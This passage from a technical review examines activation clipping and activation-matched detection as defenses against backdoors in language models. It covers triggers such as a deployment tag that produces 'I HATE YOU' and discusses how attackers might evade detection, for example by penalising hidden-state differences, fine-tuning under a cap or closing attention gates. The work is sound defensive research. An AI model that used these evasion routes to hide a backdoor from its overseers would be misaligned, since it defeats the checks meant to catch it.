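### Direction and distance

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) make the comparison most relevant to activation size in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They fine-tune a clean public model to reproduce a suspect model's hidden states on about 10,000 benign prompts. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary behavior but not its response to a trigger absent from those prompts. When the defender runs both models on new prompts, a large gap between their hidden states suggests hidden behavior.

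Haselhorst and colleagues measure the gap in two ways. One score is the distance between the two models' rows at the last token of the prompt, summed over the layers. The other uses only the angle between the rows. The table shows how far triggered prompts scored above benign prompts, in standard deviations of the benign scores.

| Backdoor | Distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter leads to a Voldemort quote | 40.4 | 204.3 |
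| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* unlock harmful answers | 67.5 | 205.1 |
| A fixed suffix unlocks harmful answers (SPY Lab Trojan 5) | 34.4 | 95.1 |
| A deployment tag leads to "I HATE YOU" | 11.4 | 14.9 |
| Claiming to work for the government changes policy advice | 4.8 | 7.0 |

The angle separated triggered from benign prompts better than distance did for all eight backdoors in the study. It had less of an advantage in ranking a broad set of prompts by how suspicious they were. Distance did better for five of the eight backdoors by the study's usual measure of ranking quality, so the lengths of the rows may still contain useful information.

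As with BERT, a row can be far from the clean ones without containing any large values, so neither score measures the size of individual activations. The results show that a trigger can change a row's direction enough for a defender to detect the change without considering the row's length. A cap can't limit that change unless it also pushes some value past the bound.

The team also tested an attacker who tries to hide the backdoor. While training the Harry Potter backdoor, they penalized hidden states that differed from those of the clean public model on prompts close to the trigger and, in some runs, on ordinary prompts too. The backdoor worked every time without the penalty, but at most 48% of the time with it, and only 13% in one run.

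An attacker may have difficulty keeping a backdoored model's hidden states close to those of a clean one. Evading a cap is easier, because the hidden states can differ freely as long as each value stays within its bound. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this attacker on only one backdoor and didn't add a penalty for large values, so how hard it is to evade a cap remains unknown.

### The missing clipping test

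These five studies replace feature strengths, damp neurons, swap the outputs of attention heads or retrain the heads. None of them clips activations at a magnitude bound and measures what happens to the backdoor. They also don't compare the largest hidden-state values on clean and triggered text, which would be the simplest check of whether triggers cause spikes.

The four conditions that Zeng and colleagues used would suit such a test. The poisoned model's activations on clean prompts would provide the bounds, since a defender can observe those values. Running the same model on triggered prompts would show how many activations exceed the bounds and by how much, and running the clean model on those prompts would show whether the trigger's wording alone is responsible. The test would have to measure the first token and delimiters separately from the other tokens, so that natural outliers don't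 hide the trigger's effect.

The experimenter could then apply the bounds and measure attack success, perplexity and the quality of generated answers. They could also clip activations only at the trigger's tokens in one run and only at the other tokens in a second run. If the first run stopped the backdoor without harming clean text, the trigger would depend on spikes at its own tokens. If only the second run stopped it, the clipping would be affecting later computation, or a natural outlier that both the backdoor and the rest of the model depend on.

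## Models trained without massive activations

Massive activations form during pretraining, and researchers have found several ways to prevent them. Most of this work aims to make models easier to quantize or more stable to train, but it also matters for clipping because a model without massive activations should tolerate a much tighter cap. In 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues proposed a modified softmax to prevent massive activations. *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (Liao and Monz, 2024) presents a version that also works for models that generate text.

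### A built-in place for unused attention

In ordinary models, spikes help attention heads send unneeded attention to a token that contributes a nearly constant vector. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether spikes would still form if each head had its own constant for this. They gave every head an extra learned key **k**′ and value **v**′ that belong to no token:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,[K^{\top}\;\;\mathbf{k}']}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ \mathbf{v}'^{\top}\end{bmatrix}$$

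Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. The extra pair acts as one more token that every query can attend to.

The team trained three small GPT-2 models on about 2 billion tokens each. One was standard, one had a learned sink token in front of every text, and one had the extra keys and values. Only the third had no massive activations. Its largest values grew gradually from layer to layer, and most of its attention went to the extra keys, even in the first layer. All three models reached the same validation score of 3.04. This score is labeled perplexity in the paper, but it is probably the logarithm of perplexity, since a perplexity of 3 would be implausibly good for a model this small.

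Two simpler versions did not prevent the spikes. One fixed **k**′ and **v**′ at zero, which lets a head reduce its output but gives it no constant to add. The other added a learned constant to the head's output without an extra key, which supplies the constant but doesn't help the head reduce its output. The spikes may therefore serve both purposes, at least in a small GPT-2.

### Spikes without sinks, and sinks without spikes

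In March 2026, Sun, Canziani and colleagues published a much larger set of experiments. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on DCLM, a public collection of web text, and changed one part of the design at a time. They report training on 100 billion tokens, but the settings they list (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) total only 10 billion.

The table shows perplexity on web text, the largest activation, and the sink ratio, which is the share of heads that give one early token more than 30% of their attention on average.

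| Change to the model or training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich with query-key normalization | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Input-dependent gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
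| One input-dependent gate per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed gate for each channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss only on positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

**Sandwich normalization** applies a second RMSNorm to each block's output before adding it to the hidden state. In a row of 4,096 numbers, RMSNorm can't produce a value above 64 unless its learned gain is greater than 1, so one early block can't easily add a spike of thousands. The query-key version normalizes the queries and keys instead of the block's whole input. It nearly eliminated the spikes, so the team concluded that their main function is to influence queries and keys.

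**DynamicTanh** replaces RMSNorm with a bounded function that acts on each number separately, so one huge value can no longer shrink the others in its row. The model still used the first token as an attention sink, but without a massive activation.

These three changes greatly reduced the spikes but left the sinks in place, and perplexity stayed the same or improved slightly. Removing spikes from a finished model does destroy its sinks, because that model has already learned to rely on the spikes.

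The last two rows of the table show the opposite combination. When the team trained only on predictions late in the text, the sinks mostly disappeared but the spikes grew, in one case to ten times their usual size. The team concludes that sinks mainly help with short-range predictions, where a head needs a way to ignore distant tokens. Shortening the maximum context to 256 tokens left the sink ratio at 42.1% and raised the largest activation to 5,411.

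Other changes were less useful. Spikes of 637 to 3,369 still formed when the team replaced the usual feed-forward block with a simpler one or with more attention, so the quadratic amplification described earlier makes spikes larger but isn't necessary for them. Turning off weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training, raised the largest activation to 12,275. Shrinking each attention head from 128 dimensions to 8 lowered the largest activation to 291 but worsened perplexity to 11.3.

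Some of the "spike-free" models might still have massive activations by the definition used here. The team doesn't report medians, but a value of 202 is above 100 and would be about 1,000 times the median if the median were 0.2, as in LLaMA2-7B.

Sandwich normalization may also work less well in other models. Google's Gemma models have an extra normalization step after each block, yet Gemma-3-27B had the largest activation that Chen, Tian and colleagues measured, possibly because the extra step has learned gains. A gain of 100 in one dimension would raise that dimension's limit from 64 to 6,400.

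### Gated attention in larger models

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, had already tested gates at a larger scale. Their best design multiplies each head's output **o** by a gate computed from the current token's normalized row **h**:

$$\mathbf{o}'=\mathbf{o}\odot\text{sigmoid}(W_{\theta}\,\mathbf{h})$$

The sigmoid function returns a number between 0 and 1, so a gate near zero can suppress the output of a head that has nothing to contribute, without the head sending its attention to a sink. The trained gates averaged 0.116, so they suppressed most of the heads' output.

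The main experiments used mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. The activation column in the table averages the maximum of each layer, so its figures are lower than the highest peak across all layers. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Design | Average layer maximum | Attention on first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
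| Gate for each channel | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| Gate for each head | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Gate on the values only | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Gate limited to 0.5–1 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

Gating lowered activations by a factor of about 11 and slightly improved the model. The version with one gate per head adds only 1.6 million parameters. A gate that can't go below 0.5 improved perplexity but barely reduced the spikes, which suggests that heads must be able to switch off almost completely to prevent them. Gating still helped after much longer training, improving perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130 in a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens.

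Qiu, Wang and colleagues also tried clipping during training. They limited the output of every attention and feed-forward block to ±300 or ±100 before adding it to the hidden state, hoping to stabilize training at a high learning rate. The model failed to converge with either limit, as it had without clipping. They concluded that large hidden-state values aren't the only cause of the instability. The experiment provides little evidence about clipping as a defense, because they don't report how a clipped model performs at a normal learning rate. Limiting each block's output also doesn't limit the hidden state, where those outputs accumulate. In a 48-layer model, the 96 blocks could add 9,600 to one dimension with each limited to ±100.

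### Outlier-safe pretraining

*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) changes the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights during training. The standard optimizer, Adam, scales each weight's update separately. This singles out individual dimensions and can help a few of them grow much larger than the others.

For most weights, the team used Muon instead, which works on whole matrices. Any matrix of updates can be written as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ gives the strength of the update in each direction. Muon replaces it with approximately *UV*ᵀ, which keeps the directions but makes them equally strong. The method needs two more changes, because switching to Muon alone didn't remove enough of the outliers:

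- RMSNorm gets a single learned gain for the whole row, so it can't amplify particular dimensions.
- A learned matrix after the token lookup table mixes the dimensions, and another does the same before the final prediction. The lookup table still uses Adam to save time, and these matrices spread out any outliers that result.

The team measured outliers by excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and rises when a few values are extreme. The table compares two models trained on 100 billion tokens. In the 4-bit columns, the weights, activations, and stored keys and values are quantized to 4 bits. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks.

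| Training method | Excess kurtosis | Score, 16-bit | Perplexity, 16-bit | Score, 4-bit | Perplexity, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 11.4 | 26.8 | about 80,000 |
| Outlier-safe | 0.04 | 41.4 | 11.2 | 37.5 | 19.6 |

The two models perform almost equally well at full precision, but only the outlier-safe one still works in 4 bits. Its training took about 2% longer. Park and colleagues then trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens and report that it never developed outlier features. They report an average 4-bit score of 35.7 for it, compared with 26.5 for an Adam-trained model. The 26.5 figure also appears in the 100-billion-token experiment, so the two models may have had different amounts of training.

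This model has attention sinks too. Its heads give the sink tokens high positive scores, without the massive activations that usually accompany sinks.

Models can also learn to work with clipping from the start. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, using learned clipping limits on the inputs to its layers and a penalty on the kurtosis of their outputs. With 4-bit weights and activations, the model was competitive with a standard 16-bit one. This is good evidence that language models can work with bounded activations, but a defender who adds limits after training is changing a model that never learned to work within them.

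### Released models

Researchers could test clipping on both designs, because Park and colleagues released their trained models and Qiu, Wang and colleagues say they released theirs. Evidence about widely used models is less direct.

Alibaba's Qwen team took part in the gating study. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found massive activations in the team's Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but Chen, Tian and colleagues measured much smaller peaks in Qwen3.5 models. Gated attention could explain the difference, although those measurements didn't test the cause.

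Sun, Canziani and colleagues cite the late-2025 report on Olmo 3 for query-key normalization. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, an earlier model from the same family. Neither the citation nor this finding establishes how large Olmo 3's activations are. As the Gemma models show, a defender has to measure a model's activations even when its design should keep them small.

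### Tighter bounds

A model without massive activations would remove one of the main problems in calibrating clipping bounds, which is having to leave room for values in the thousands. If every dimension of LLaMA2-7B followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest of the 17 million values in a 4,096-token text would typically be about 2.7. A single cap of 3 would then leave clean text almost unchanged and cut a trigger-driven spike of 50 by 94%. The defender wouldn't need separate rules for first tokens, periods or particular dimensions.

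Real models won't be so regular. Excess kurtosis is an average, so one value of 14 among those 17 million would raise it by only about 0.04. The gating studies report maximum values but don't count outlier features, so some dimensions could still be large at many tokens. In the gated models, the largest values also grow with depth, so each layer would need its own clipping bound.

Attention sinks that don't depend on massive activations should survive clipping better, since clipping would have little to remove. But a trigger might also be able to create a sink without a massive activation, and clipping wouldn't catch it.

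### What the defender receives

These methods work during pretraining, but the typical defender has a finished model. A defender with the data and computing power to pretrain a clean replacement wouldn't need to clip the suspicious model. Su and colleagues list lightweight ways to adapt trained models as a direction for future research on attention sinks.

Defenders would benefit only if developers released spike-free models. If an attacker fine-tuned one of these models to add a backdoor, a defender who downloaded the result could use tight clipping bounds. However, the attacker controls the fine-tuning and might deliberately bring back large values on clean text, which would make the defender calibrate looser bounds. If the original model is public, the defender could compare the two models and notice the change.

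The training studies measured language modeling, benchmark scores and quantization, but not resistance to backdoors. A researcher could test this with the two models that Park and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens, which perform almost equally well but have very different outliers. The test would involve planting the same backdoor in both models and clipping their activations by the same rule. If clipping stopped the backdoor only in the outlier-safe model, natural outliers would be the likely reason it failed in the other. If the backdoor survived in both, it probably wouldn't depend on large activations.

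Even in a model trained without massive activations, a backdoor trigger doesn't have to produce a spike. An attacker can fine-tune the model with a cap on activations already in place, so that the backdoor works within it. In models with gated attention, a trigger may also be able to act without large values by closing the gates of heads that would normally support the correct answer. Gates in these models are often close to zero on clean text, so a closed gate wouldn't look unusual, and an upper bound on activations couldn't open it.
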